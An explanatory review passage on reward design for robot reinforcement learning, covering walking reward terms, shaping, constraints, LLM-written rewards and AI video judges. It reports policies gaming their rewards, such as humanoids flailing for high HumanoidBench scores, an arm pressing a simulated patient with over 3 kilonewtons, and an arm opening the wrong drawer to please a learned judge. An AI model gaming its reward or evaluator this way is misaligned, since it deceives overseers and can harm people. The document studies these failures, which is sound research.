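The first part grows when the commanded joint angles change quickly, the second when they speed up or reverse suddenly, and the third when the commands are large. According to Kim and colleagues, smooth outputs are crucial for preventing motor vibration on a physical robot. The force limit is also there because of the hardware. BRUCE weighs about 47 newtons, so it can stand on one foot without penalty, but a landing at 100 newtons lowers the reward by half a point.

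The weights are hard to judge by eye. If the commanded speed is 0.1 metres per second and the robot stands still, its error of 0.1 still gives a φ of 0.90, so it loses only 0.11 of the 1.2 points for walking speed. If the foot schedule always has one foot in the air, a robot with both feet down also gets half the points for following it. In total, a robot that stands upright and still earns about 4.5 points a step, while one that walks perfectly earns 5.2 plus any points for lifting its feet. At this speed, the foot terms encourage walking far more than the speed term does.

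None of the 12 terms penalizes falling directly, but a fall ends the attempt, so the robot loses the reward it would have earned afterward. Huang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.994, so a robot earning 5.2 points a step gives up about 5.2/(1 − 0.994), or 870 points, by falling. Ending the attempt deters falling only if an ordinary step scores above zero. If every step scored between −1 and 0, a robot could do best by falling immediately. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2025), Freitag, Ceder and colleagues trained a mobile robot to drive around obstacles, and scaled their reward terms from −1 to 1 so that it would not learn to crash at once.

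Recent rewards often have fewer terms. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, used fewer than ten, while earlier designs often had more than 20. Their reward has no foot schedule. It rewards following the commanded speed, lifting the feet and not falling, and penalises extreme poses, crossed feet, a tilted torso and abrupt commands. Two types of humanoid learned to walk on rough ground in 15 minutes of training on one graphics card, and the policies also worked on the physical robots. A reward with few terms can therefore be enough, although the experiment did not compare it with a longer one. The short training time was due more to the training method than to the reward, since a standard method was much slower with the same reward.

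### Removing a term or turning it up

Huang and colleagues left energy out of the 12 reward terms so that they could test different ways of limiting it. They measured energy as the absolute value of torque times joint speed, summed over the joints. In one set of runs, they multiplied this sum by a weight and subtracted it from the reward, trying nine weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Low weights saved no energy, high weights made the robot unstable and prone to falling, and no weight in between gave a good trade-off between energy use and stability.

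Removing a useful reward term can sharply lower a robot's success rate. *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (2026) trained a humanoid to balance on one leg, with a success rate of 98.9%. Without a reward for keeping a margin of time before toppling, the rate fell to 73.3%. Removing a similar term based on distance lowered it by 16 points. The largest drop, 43 points, came with the reward unchanged, when the policy's inputs no longer included the motion of the robot's centre of mass, which it needs to sense which way the robot is tipping.

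Two reward terms can also conflict. Gagné-Labelle, Atanassov and Havoutis (2025), in *Acrobotics*, trained a four-legged robot to cross obstacles at a commanded speed, but it consistently exceeded that speed, by 41% on average. They think the cause was a separate reward for heading towards the next goal, which the robot could collect in full while moving faster than commanded. They did not test this explanation by retraining the robot without that reward.

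### Potential-based shaping on a simulated humanoid

In theory, a designer can add potential-based terms at any weight without changing the best policy. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) tested how much of this holds for a simulated humanoid running at up to about 3.5 metres per second. The baseline reward had eight terms, including speed, turning, smoothness, torque and a penalty of 100 for toppling or self-collision. The researchers then added three posture terms, for an upright torso, a body height of 60 cm and straight, symmetrical legs. The direct version of these terms rewarded the robot at every step for having good posture, while the potential-based version rewarded it only for improving its posture and penalised it when its posture got worse.

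Each version was trained ten times, at about half an hour per run. All three learned at nearly the same speed, though the potential-based version was slightly faster and scored slightly higher on the baseline terms. Its results also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.9 for direct shaping and 2.0 for the baseline alone. Earlier studies that found large gains in learning speed had mostly used grid worlds and other small problems.

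The weights made a much bigger difference. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of one posture term at a time, from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. The potential-based version learned about equally well across the range. With direct shaping, high weights made the robot hold the rewarded posture and neglect everything else. The reward for an upright torso did the most harm, because a running body has to lean and sway. Even at the tuned weights, the direct version kept the body at a height of 59.6 cm, almost exactly the target, while the potential-based version ran at 63.9 cm.

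Robots trained on the baseline reward alone ran with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. The potential-based terms fixed this, though according to the theorem they would have changed nothing if training always found the best policy. Jeon and colleagues suggest that turned-in legs help an untrained robot avoid toppling, and that the gait then persists. If so, the added terms helped training move away from a poor gait that the baseline reward had never favoured.

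The experiment also departed from the theorem's conditions. Training was unstable when the shaping terms included the discount factor, so Jeon and colleagues set it to 1 there but kept 0.99 for the return. The potentials then no longer cancel completely. In an attempt without a fixed end, they add up to

$$\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\big(\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big) = -\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\,\Phi(s_{k+1})$$

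The last part is direct shaping at one hundredth of the weight. A potential-based term at ten times its tuned weight of 1 therefore affects the best policy only as much as a direct bonus of 0.1 per step, which is small next to the speed term's weight of 10. The term is no longer guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, but the error is small enough that the term's weight hardly matters, which fits what Jeon and colleagues measured.

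### Imitating a reference motion

A designer can replace many posture and foot terms by giving the robot a movement to copy. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this approach for the company's Figure 02 robot. The reward is higher when the robot's gait follows recorded human walking, with heel strikes, toe-offs and arm swings timed with the legs. Other terms cover commanded speed, power use, and robustness to pushes and uneven ground. Thousands of simulated robots with different physical properties practise at once, and a single network learns to control them all. Figure then ran that network on ten physical robots without adjusting it for each one. The company published no weights and no rate of falls, so its account describes current practice but doesn't show how much each part contributes.

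The quality of the recorded movement affects how many other terms the reward needs. *OmniRetarget* (2025) explains that earlier designs used many extra terms, such as one for foot contact time, to make up for errors in the recordings. With cleaner recordings, five reward terms were enough to train a humanoid to move objects and interact with its surroundings.

Imitating a reference motion can also conflict with doing the task. *RuN* (2025) found that removing the reference motion made its humanoid follow the commanded speed better but move much less naturally. Removing only the task reward made it imitate the motion better but fail at the task.

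A recording of a successful movement does not show what to do after a fall. *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) tested this on a martial-arts motion, with attempts of up to 500 steps, some starting with the robot on the floor. Giving the robot three seconds (150 steps) to get up before an attempt could end did not help by itself, and attempts ended after about 150 steps with the robot still down. The full design also rewarded body height and orientation, and the robot got up and completed the motion. Without the height reward, it lasted 300 to 400 steps and followed part of the motion, but never recovered from a fall. Without the orientation reward, training collapsed after about 5,000 rounds. The full design needed about 16,000 rounds of training, compared with 2,500 for copying the motion alone.

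### Raising difficulty in stages

Training can also start with an easier version of the task. Gagné-Labelle and colleagues gave each type of obstacle 20 levels of difficulty, so that steps, for example, rose from 10 to 80 cm. A simulated robot moved up a level if it covered more than 80% of the distance expected at its commanded speed, and down a level if it covered less than 40%. *Kinematics-Aware Multi-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Force-Capable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2025) compared training a humanoid's legs with and without staged difficulty. Training settled on a stable policy by round 8,000 with stages but never did without them.

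The reward itself can become harder in stages. Freitag and colleagues subtracted a penalty for the size of each motor command from the rewards of 15 standard simulated tasks, which give up to 1 point per step. A simulated walker with six motors can lose up to 6 points per step at full effort, so the combined reward may favor doing nothing early in training. With the full reward from the start, some policies never learned tasks such as running and got most of their return by keeping their commands small. Training first on the task alone and adding the penalty later worked as well or better in almost all cases.

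Their follow-up tests help explain why. Erasing the policy at the switch between stages removed most of the benefit, so the main gain came from starting the second stage with a policy that could already do the task. On the mobile robot, phasing the penalty in gradually worked about as well as adding it all at once. The final reward is the same with or without stages, so staging cannot fix a bad reward. If the best policy under the full reward is to lie still, enough further training could lead the robot back to that policy.

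Seo and colleagues do something similar with their humanoids. Their penalties start small and grow as the robots learn to stay up for longer.

### Limits in place of penalties

Some requirements are easier to state as limits than as weights, because an engineer can interpret a limit such as 60 joules in 24 seconds before any training, but not an energy weight of 0.01. Huang and colleagues used this limit for walking at 0.1 metres per second. During training, their program raised the energy penalty while the robot exceeded the limit and lowered it when the robot was under. On the physical robot, their policy used about 2.3 times less energy than one trained with a fixed energy penalty.

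Part of that gain may come from timing. The adjustable penalty starts at zero and grows during training, so the robot can begin learning to walk before saving energy matters much, as in Freitag and colleagues' two stages. A penalty that grew on a fixed schedule would help separate the two effects, but Huang and colleagues did not test one.

In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) used limits to stop a humanoid from shaking. They allowed joint accelerations of up to 600 radians per second squared in the legs, which have to react to the ground, but only 20 in the arms. Each step over a limit had at least a 50% chance of ending the attempt for the arms and 25% for the legs, and the robot then lost all later reward. The risk began at 70% of the limit. On the physical robot, arm commands changed 2.5 times less from step to step than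 under a reward with smoothness penalties, while leg commands changed about as much. In simulation, the robot followed its commanded speed nearly as well as it did with the penalties, scoring 35.0 compared with 36.0.

In simulation, Panchal and colleagues' method, which sets separate limits for arms and legs, scored 0.65 on arm smoothness, where lower is better. An existing constraint method with one set of limits for the whole body scored 1.63, and smoothness penalties scored 1.72. The separate limits may therefore explain more of the improvement than the use of limits itself. Panchal and colleagues did not test penalties with separate weights for arms and legs.

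Limits also need tuning. When Panchal and colleagues started the warning zone at 50% of each limit, training failed. *CaT* (2024), which developed the idea of ending attempts with some probability, found that strict enforcement prevents learning because an untrained robot breaks some limit almost immediately, ending the attempt before it can learn from it.

Kim and colleagues made the broadest test of whether constraints save designers work. They kept only three reward terms, for following commands, low torque and smoothness, and replaced the rest with 11 constraints on things such as joint angles, body contact, gait and foot height. They trained seven simulated robots, one of them two-legged, with masses from 11 to 135 kg, and changed only the weight of the torque reward between robots. On one robot, the policy still met every constraint after they doubled the weight of either the torque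 or the smoothness reward. Three rewards and 11 constraints involve at least as many choices as BRUCE's 12 terms, but many of the constraints come straight from a robot's specifications or have familiar units, so a designer who wants the feet to rise 10 cm can enter that number directly.

It is unclear how many constraints a humanoid can learn under. Huang and colleagues found that training had trouble converging as they added more constraints, and kept only two, for energy and left-right symmetry. They suspect that a humanoid has far fewer acceptable ways to move than a four-legged robot. Kim and colleagues' two-legged robot learned with all 11, though only in simulation.

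### Hammering a nail in 2017

For tasks done with the hands, demonstrations can provide much of the guidance that shaping terms would otherwise provide. In a hammering experiment from *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017), a simulated hand with 24 joints had to pick up a hammer and drive a nail fully into a board.

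| Training | Attempts to reach 90% success | Simulated robot time |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | Never reached | – |
| Shaped reward | About 90,000 | 50 hours |
| Sparse reward and 25 demonstrations | 11,000 | 6.1 hours |

The hours are the robot's time in the simulator, where each attempt lasts two seconds. The shaped reward produced an awkward grip, which Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of turning a person's sense of how to hammer into a formula.

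The demonstrations, which people recorded in virtual reality, were not enough by themselves. A policy cloned from them could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. The policy learned the rest by practising with the sparse reward. Throughout this practice, training also pulled the policy towards the demonstrations, a little less strongly in each round.

Demonstrations also cut the time needed to learn to move a ball from 98 hours to 5.8, and to open a door from 16.2 hours to 4.7. When the researchers changed the ball's size and weight, the policy trained with demonstrations performed better than the one trained on a shaped reward. The fourth task, turning a pen in the hand, is weaker evidence. People found it hard to demonstrate without a sense of touch, so the demonstrations came from a program trained on a shaped reward. The 3.3 hours reported for that task exclude the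 work of designing that reward and training the program.

Simulated experience is much faster to collect now. Jeon and colleagues ran 4,096 robots at once, and 50 hours divided among that many robots is 44 seconds each. Saving 44 hours matters less in a simulator than it did in 2017, but saving time still matters on a physical robot, where *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that 20 demonstrations halved the learning time. Large models trained on many tasks can also now provide the basic skill that came from the 25 demonstrations, as in Shi and colleagues' bowl experiment. But shaped rewards still take labour to write, and as Understanding AI points out, they don't transfer well between tasks.

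### Why walking worked and handling objects did not

According to Understanding AI, nearly every company that makes humanoid robots now teaches them to walk by reinforcement learning in a simulator. No method is as widely used for teaching them to use their hands.

Part of the reason is that an untrained robot gets useful feedback more often when learning to walk than when learning to use a hammer. From the first attempt, a walking robot gets a higher reward for falling after two steps than after one. A robot hand waving near a hammer gets no useful feedback on driving the nail unless someone has written a reward for each stage of the task. In Rajeswaran and colleagues' experiments, the only task the hand learned from a sparse reward was turning a pen, where random movements sometimes succeeded.

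A walking reward is also reusable because it mostly describes the robot's own body. The same terms work on different ground and, with small changes, on different robots. A reward for hammering doesn't help train a robot to open a door. Even within hammering, a secure grasp may be wrong for the next stage, since a hand can hold a hammer firmly in a way that makes it impossible to swing.

Simulators model walking better than gripping, and varied practice can make a walking policy robust. Understanding AI describes a policy from the company Skild that had practised for the equivalent of 1,000 years and could still control a four-legged robot after engineers sawed its legs in half.

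Simulation training can work for some manipulation tasks as well as for walking. Seo and colleagues trained a humanoid in simulation to copy a recorded human motion, and the robot then lifted a physical box. The recording provided the order of movements, which a reward for hammering has to spell out, and a large rigid box doesn't need a delicate grip.

### What the simulator leaves out

A policy can exploit gaps in the simulator's rules as well as in the reward. Gagné-Labelle and colleagues compared their policy with one trained by a rival method, and the rival policy seemed better at getting down from the highest boxes and stairs. When they watched the simulation, they saw that it often jumped or fell off and carried on. This counted as a success because none of the rules for ending an attempt covered that kind of fall, although it could break a physical robot's leg.

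The simulator can also supply measurements that a physical robot lacks. Almost every walking reward depends on the body's true speed, which a robot's onboard sensors cannot measure without a well-calibrated estimation system. A robot without such a system needs a different reward to keep learning outside the simulator. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) designed one that uses only the robot's motion sensor. With it, two types of humanoid learned to walk from 14 minutes of simulated experience.

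Other quantities are missing from both the simulator and the reward. Figure acknowledges that a policy trained in simulation "is guaranteed to work only on these simulated robots". Huang and colleagues measure energy as torque times joint speed because friction and heat losses are too hard to calculate. By this measure, a robot standing still with bent knees uses no energy because its joints aren't moving, but a real robot's motors draw current and heat up in that position.

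## Experiments with rewards written or judged by AI models

Since 2023, researchers have automated much of reward engineering by using large language models to write and revise the reward code. They have also trained other models to score the robot's behaviour from video.

### Eureka

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that later work on automatic reward writing followed. The researchers gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4 a short description of a task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions as short Python programs. The researchers trained a policy on each one and measured the results with the task metric. GPT-4 then received the best program, along with a record of how each of its terms and the metric had changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions. Each search ran for five rounds, and each task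 had five searches, so finding one reward could take 400 trained policies.

The record of each term is useful because the metric alone does not show what to change. For example, if a penalty for fast movement stays at zero throughout training, it has no effect. When Ma and colleagues left this record out, the average score on one group of nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

The full test covered 29 tasks with ten types of simulated robot, from a four-legged walker to a pair of human-like hands. Eureka reports that its rewards beat those written by the tasks' designers on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised gain of 52%, but the 83% appears to include ties, since the detailed results show Eureka matching or exceeding the human reward on 24 of the 29. The comparison favoured Eureka because each search picked its best reward by the same metric used in the comparison, but it also favoured the human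 rewards because the training settings had been tuned for them.

Many of the winning programs correlated only weakly with the human rewards. On several two-handed tasks, a search that started from the human reward did better than both the human reward itself and a search from scratch. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a reward.

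### Comparing the successors

Researchers have since published many variations on Eureka, but the results are hard to compare because the tasks, models and amounts of training differ. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, an October 2026 paper from Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh, introduces a benchmark, BIRD, to make them easier to compare. BIRD rebuilds 14 published methods inside one program. Each method goes through the same stages: write rewards, check the code, train policies, evaluate them, and choose which rewards to revise. Researchers can change one stage without changing the others.

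One run was a single round of Eureka's method on a task in which a simulated arm has to press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions, all of which passed the automatic code checks. The same method trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best reward produced a policy that pressed the button in 89% of attempts, and the worst produced one that never did. The search kept the best reward and gave the language model a record of how its terms for reaching, pressing and staying centred changed during training. The model used this record to write the next version.

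The code checks did not distinguish the 89% reward from the 0% one. An engineer who had written only the worst of the eight rewards might well have blamed the training method.

The main comparison covered six methods on 21 tasks from four simulated suites. MuJoCo has simple bodies that run, hop or swim, and Meta-World has an arm that works with doors, drawers and buttons. In Assistax, an arm helps a patient with tasks such as eating or scratching an itch, and in HumanoidBench, a humanoid walks and crawls. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Five methods trained 40 policies per search, and the sixth trained four.

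REvolve, which keeps several separate groups of promising rewards instead of a single winner, did best on every suite except HumanoidBench. The differences among the other five methods were mostly too small to rank them.

The researchers then tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in up to three methods, on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the policy from the point in training where it earned the most reward, not the last one
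- giving the language model a summary of the results
- scoring each candidate by task success
- leaving the last four turns of the exchange in the prompt

The choices without a clear benefit included advice on writing rewards, the simulator's source code, and the record of each reward term that had helped Eureka. The record may still be useful, since the tasks were different, many of the estimates were imprecise, and Claude Opus 5 may need less guidance than GPT-4 did in 2023. BIRD did not vary the language model, so it cannot show whether the newer model needs less guidance.

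Simple choices also worked well in combination. The researchers started from RDA, a method that ranks policies by having a model rate videos of them. They tried 24 variants on four Meta-World tasks and ended with five additions. The resulting method never used the benchmark score during its search, but it outranked every published method except REvolve, including those that did use the score. A version that ranked candidates by the benchmark's own reward came first overall. The top two stayed in the same order when the researchers left out every task they had used in development.

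Later rounds of revision helped less, probably because they mainly adjusted weights. Revision also did not bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's own, and closeness to those rewards did not predict how well a policy scored. Singh and colleagues' formula allows for this, since the best reward for training need not resemble the one a person would write.

A reward's rank can also depend on how skilled the policy already is. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) copied a partly trained policy, trained each copy briefly on a different reward and compared the results. The rankings were unstable early in training, and one reward became clearly better only later. On a simulated cabinet-opening task, starting with a reward for partial progress and then switching to one closer to the task gave a final success score of 0.163, compared with 0.022 when the second reward was used throughout.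 Each figure averages eight runs that varied a lot, and no single schedule suited every set of rewards. Still, a search that tests each reward on an untrained policy could discard one that would have been best later.

### High scores and unnatural movement

In all of these results, success is measured by a benchmark's score. To see what the scores meant, two of BIRD's authors watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced them. They rated whether the robot completed the task and how natural its behaviour was, meaning how closely it matched what they expected.

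For the walking and crawling humanoid, nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed their limbs while keeping the posture and speed that the reward measured. The researchers also wrote two control programs by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned comparable rewards, so the fault was in the benchmark's reward rather than the training.

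In the itch-scratching task, one policy scored well even though it at one point pressed the simulated patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. Assistax also includes a second reward that represents the patient's preferences, and the policy did poorly on it. The search could have used this second reward to reject the policy, but it did not.

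The study is small, and both raters helped write the paper. Only 24 clips have completion ratings from both raters, and only 17 have naturalness ratings from both. They chose clips to cover a range of scores, so nine out of 67 is not an estimate of how often a search produces such a policy. But a few examples are enough to show that a high score does not guarantee acceptable behaviour. The simulator also measured the force on the patient's arm, so that result does not depend on anyone's opinion.

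### Learning a reward from comparisons

"Natural" is hard to put into a formula, but people can often say which of two clips looks better. A reward model can learn from those answers. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe the method in its most common use, training chatbots, and it works the same way for robots. A network gives each clip a score $R$, which for a robot can be the sum of the rewards it gives to each step. The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers clip A:

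$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

A difference of 1 means a 73% chance that people prefer A, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability of the answers people gave.

The formula uses only the difference between the two clips' scores. If the clips have the same length, adding 0.2 to the reward for every step leaves that difference unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine whether an ordinary step should earn slightly more or slightly less than zero. The designer has to set the zero point separately, because it determines whether a walking robot gains or loses reward by staying upright.

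Comparisons also take a lot of human time and reflect only what people can see, as researchers found when a simulated claw fooled its human judges. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, describes several that have an AI model make the comparisons instead.

### Training a model to judge video

The AI judges are usually vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Some need no extra training, so a researcher can give one a written description of the task and a few dozen video frames, and ask whether the robot succeeded or how far it got. A method called GVL shuffles the frames so that the model cannot simply give each one a higher progress score than the last.

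Training a specialised judge requires examples of failure, but robot datasets consist mostly of successes. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) made failures from successful recordings. They kept the video and changed the instruction, so that a robot putting a cup on a plate might become a failed attempt to put it in a sink. They also cut videos short and labelled them as partial progress. They added recordings of robots running policies, and trained two models on 45,000 examples to score a whole attempt from 1 to 5.

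The five-point scale came from an experiment in simulation. Policies trained on a learned progress score did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's own reward, while policies trained on a learned yes-or-no judgment did much worse. More accurate judges led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

Other judges score behaviour moment by moment. According to *ProcVLM* (2026), Robometer learns to predict progress and success at each frame, and also learns from comparisons between whole attempts. Robo-Dopamine compares an earlier image with a later one and estimates how much progress the robot has made toward the goal, giving a negative number for a setback.

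An AI judge can learn only some of what it needs from artificial failures. Some developers play successful videos backwards to represent lost progress, but Liang and colleagues point out that a real failure, such as dropping an object, does not look like a success in reverse. Shortening or reversing a successful video also does not show a robot putting the right cup on the wrong shelf.

### How accurate the judges are

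Human ratings set a rough upper limit on what a judge could learn from video, and their accuracy varies a lot by task. In BIRD's rating study, the correlation between people's completion ratings and the benchmark score was 0.78 on Meta-World, 0.57 on MuJoCo, 0.36 on Assistax and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. Viewers can see whether a drawer is open, but the Assistax clips often did not show whether the tool was touching the patient, let alone how hard. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated completion in these clips at 0.45 on average, while the average score based on the simulator's measurements was 0.24.

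The low figure for HumanoidBench, 0.26, has two causes. Speed is hard to judge from video when a robot is flailing, and the raters did not count flailing as walking, whereas the benchmark's flawed reward function rewarded it. The raters' average was 0.10, compared with 0.33 for the benchmark.

Claude Opus 5 judged the same kind of clips about as accurately as people did when the policies were poor. On high-scoring policies, its average error was 0.42, compared with about 0.23 for people. A search that relies on such a judge therefore gets less accurate guidance as its policies improve.

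Tests on video of physical robots also gave mixed results. *OSCAR* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 100 clips, half of them successes. The model recognised 90% of the failures but only 66% of the successes. Although it was more likely to reject a success than approve a failure, its rewards could still mislead a policy that rarely succeeds. If a policy succeeds in 5% of its attempts, a judge with those error rates would approve 3.3% of all attempts correctly and 9.5% wrongly, so about three-quarters of the attempts it rewarded would be failures.

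Later judges do better, at least on familiar robots. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a judge on 52,598 recorded attempts. On 268 new attempts by a type of robot in the training data, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, was 95.2%. On 459 attempts from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, it was 78.2%, slightly below the 79.4% of the general model Chen started from. Chen had looked at the test sets during development, so these figures may be a little high. A person who labelled 200 further clips from the public could not tell in 65 of them whether the robot had succeeded.

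Judging how well a robot did a task is harder than judging whether it finished. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three reward models, including GVL and Robo-Dopamine, with people's rankings of real attempts. The models put pairs of attempts in the same order as people did 72% to 77% of the time for picking and placing, but only 52% to 62% of the time for using tools. Guessing would get 50%. In one video, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl that the instruction said to avoid, yet all three models gave it high rewards. In another, two of the models kept raising the reward as nuts spilled outside the plate.

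In the broadest test, Liang and colleagues ran 27 judges on 1,117 videos of five types of robot. When several videos showed attempts at the same task, the final scores from three of the best judges, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, identified the most complete attempt at least three-quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice.

The judges were much worse at noticing setbacks, such as a dropped object. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of images, it caught 36% of the setbacks, and only a third of those it reported were real. When it looked at the whole video in order, 74% of its reports were correct, but it caught only 24% of the setbacks. General-purpose models in particular had trouble with objects put in the wrong place, which look like progress unless the judge checks the instruction. No judge could report that the camera had missed the decisive moment.

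Such weaknesses went unnoticed partly because of a popular test, which measures whether scores rise during a successful video. Liang and colleagues point out that a program that bases its scores only on elapsed time gets a perfect result on this test.

A judge that rewards progress but misses setbacks has the same flaw as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle reward. A robot could earn more by placing a cup, knocking it over and placing it again than by placing it once. Choosing the best of ten finished attempts is safer, because ten attempts are less likely than thousands to include one that exploits the judge's errors.

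### Training against a judge

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a policy does get those chances. They further trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's success score as the reward. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate of opening the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's measure of completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer openings almost unchanged. RoboReward's 8-billion-parameter model caused the same problem as Robometer.

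The researchers then ran the policies on a physical arm, with 120 attempts per row:

| Reward used in the extra training | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Simulator's measure of completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Robometer with re-rendered images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The differences in success between the three trained versions could be due to chance. The 14-point gap in wrong-drawer openings between Robometer and the simulator's measure is probably not due to chance, although its 95% interval is wide, from about 4 to 25 points.

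Two common checks would have missed the problem. The success rate rose during training, and Robometer seemed accurate beforehand. Given one random success and one random failure by the starting policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But in most failures the arm achieved very little, which makes them easy to recognise. Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer.

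A formula for training that keeps a policy close to its starting point explains the result. In the ideal case, the new probability of any attempt $\tau$ is proportional to

$$p_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the reward and a larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer openings 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. If every attempt scored exactly its group's average and β were 0.5, success would rise from 17% to about 30% and wrong-drawer openings from 14% to about 23%. Both would grow at the expense of attempts that achieved little. The judge does not have to prefer the wrong drawer for this to happen. It only has to score the wrong drawer above the average attempt.

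If the true reward is the success rate, this would not be reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the trained policy succeeds more often than the one it started from. For it to qualify, the designer would also have to consider opening the wrong drawer worse than opening none.

The formula leads to a test that a designer can run before training. Luo and colleagues label a few hundred attempts by the starting policy, score them with the judge, and check whether the wrong-object failures score above the attempts they could replace. The test was correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. In one study, a robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a similar one. The test flagged one of three arrangements, and wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement. They fell to zero in the other two.

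They also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object that the instruction does not mention to its starting position and redraws the images, which Robometer then scores. An arm that opened the wrong drawer then appears to have opened nothing. The fix needs no human labels, but it would not work for practice on a physical robot because it needs a simulator to move the objects back.

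### The case for automation

These results are not a reason to go back to hand-written rewards. People wrote the HumanoidBench reward that allowed hopping backwards, so the flaw was there before the search found it. In 2023, rewards found by a search were already beating experts' rewards on most tasks. BIRD's researchers have since improved on the published search methods with 24 quick variations, and they expect further searching to do better still.

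Optimists can also point out that the feedback need not be a success rate. Ma and colleagues had a person watch a simulated humanoid run and type comments on its movement, which GPT-4 used to revise the reward. Twenty people outside the project then compared videos of the resulting policy and the one trained with Eureka's highest-scoring reward. A large majority preferred the policy shaped by comments, which ran a little slower but had a steadier gait. In a successor, DrEureka, the instructions for writing the reward also call for smooth, stable motion. RDA splits an instruction into parts and has a model rate each part from video, because a single success rate can favour policies that reach the goal but ignore the rest of the instruction.

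When Tian and colleagues showed GVL, an AI judge, real videos of robots failing, its rankings moved closer to people's and it made fewer serious errors. The researchers want laboratories to publish the failed, clumsy and dangerous attempts they usually throw away.

However, feedback on how a robot performs a task requires people to agree on what looks natural. The two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. They readily agreed that a flailing humanoid was not walking properly, but agreed less often about how an arm should move. BIRD's researchers suspect that stronger searches will widen the gap between score and naturalness unless they also optimise for naturalness. They also recommend giving a judge measurements as well as video when success depends on something a camera cannot show. For the scratching robot, that measurement would be the force on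 the patient's arm.

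## How people design rewards and how robots have exploited them

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 22 had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then observed 30 people designing a reward for a small test problem, and more than half wrote one that encoded the wrong task.

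### Thirty designers and one small problem

The participants came from four American research universities. All had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth, and 17 were doctoral students. Each had an hour to work on a version of the problem with the hungry and thirsty creature, which Singh and colleagues had used to study optimal rewards. Each attempt lasted 200 steps, and the task metric was again the number of steps without hunger. The first 12 participants struggled on a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 got a four-by-four grid.

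Participants chose a training method, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They then submitted the setup they thought best, with a $10 bonus for the ten top performers. All but one participant shaped the reward, although every training method on offer could learn from the task metric alone.

Booth and colleagues judged each submitted reward by calculating the best policy for it and comparing that policy's score on the task metric with the highest possible score. Because they calculated the policy directly, bad luck in training could not affect the comparison. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners of the grid, but only 14 did when food and water were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants, or 53%, had written a reward that encoded the wrong task in at least one layout.

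One participant's invalid reward looked like this:

| State of the creature | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The participant explained that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. This is a reasonable ranking of the four states, but the best policy under the participant's reward values is to stand at the water and drink forever.

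Rough arithmetic shows why. A creature gets 1 point a step while eating and 0.3 while staying at the water, so eating gains it 0.7 a step. Thirst returns after about ten steps on average, so a meal adds about 7 points. On the smaller grid, the food can be nine steps from the water. The creature has to walk back hungry and thirsty, getting −1 a step instead of 0.3, so it loses 9 × 1.3 = 11.7 points. Thirst may also return before it reaches the food.

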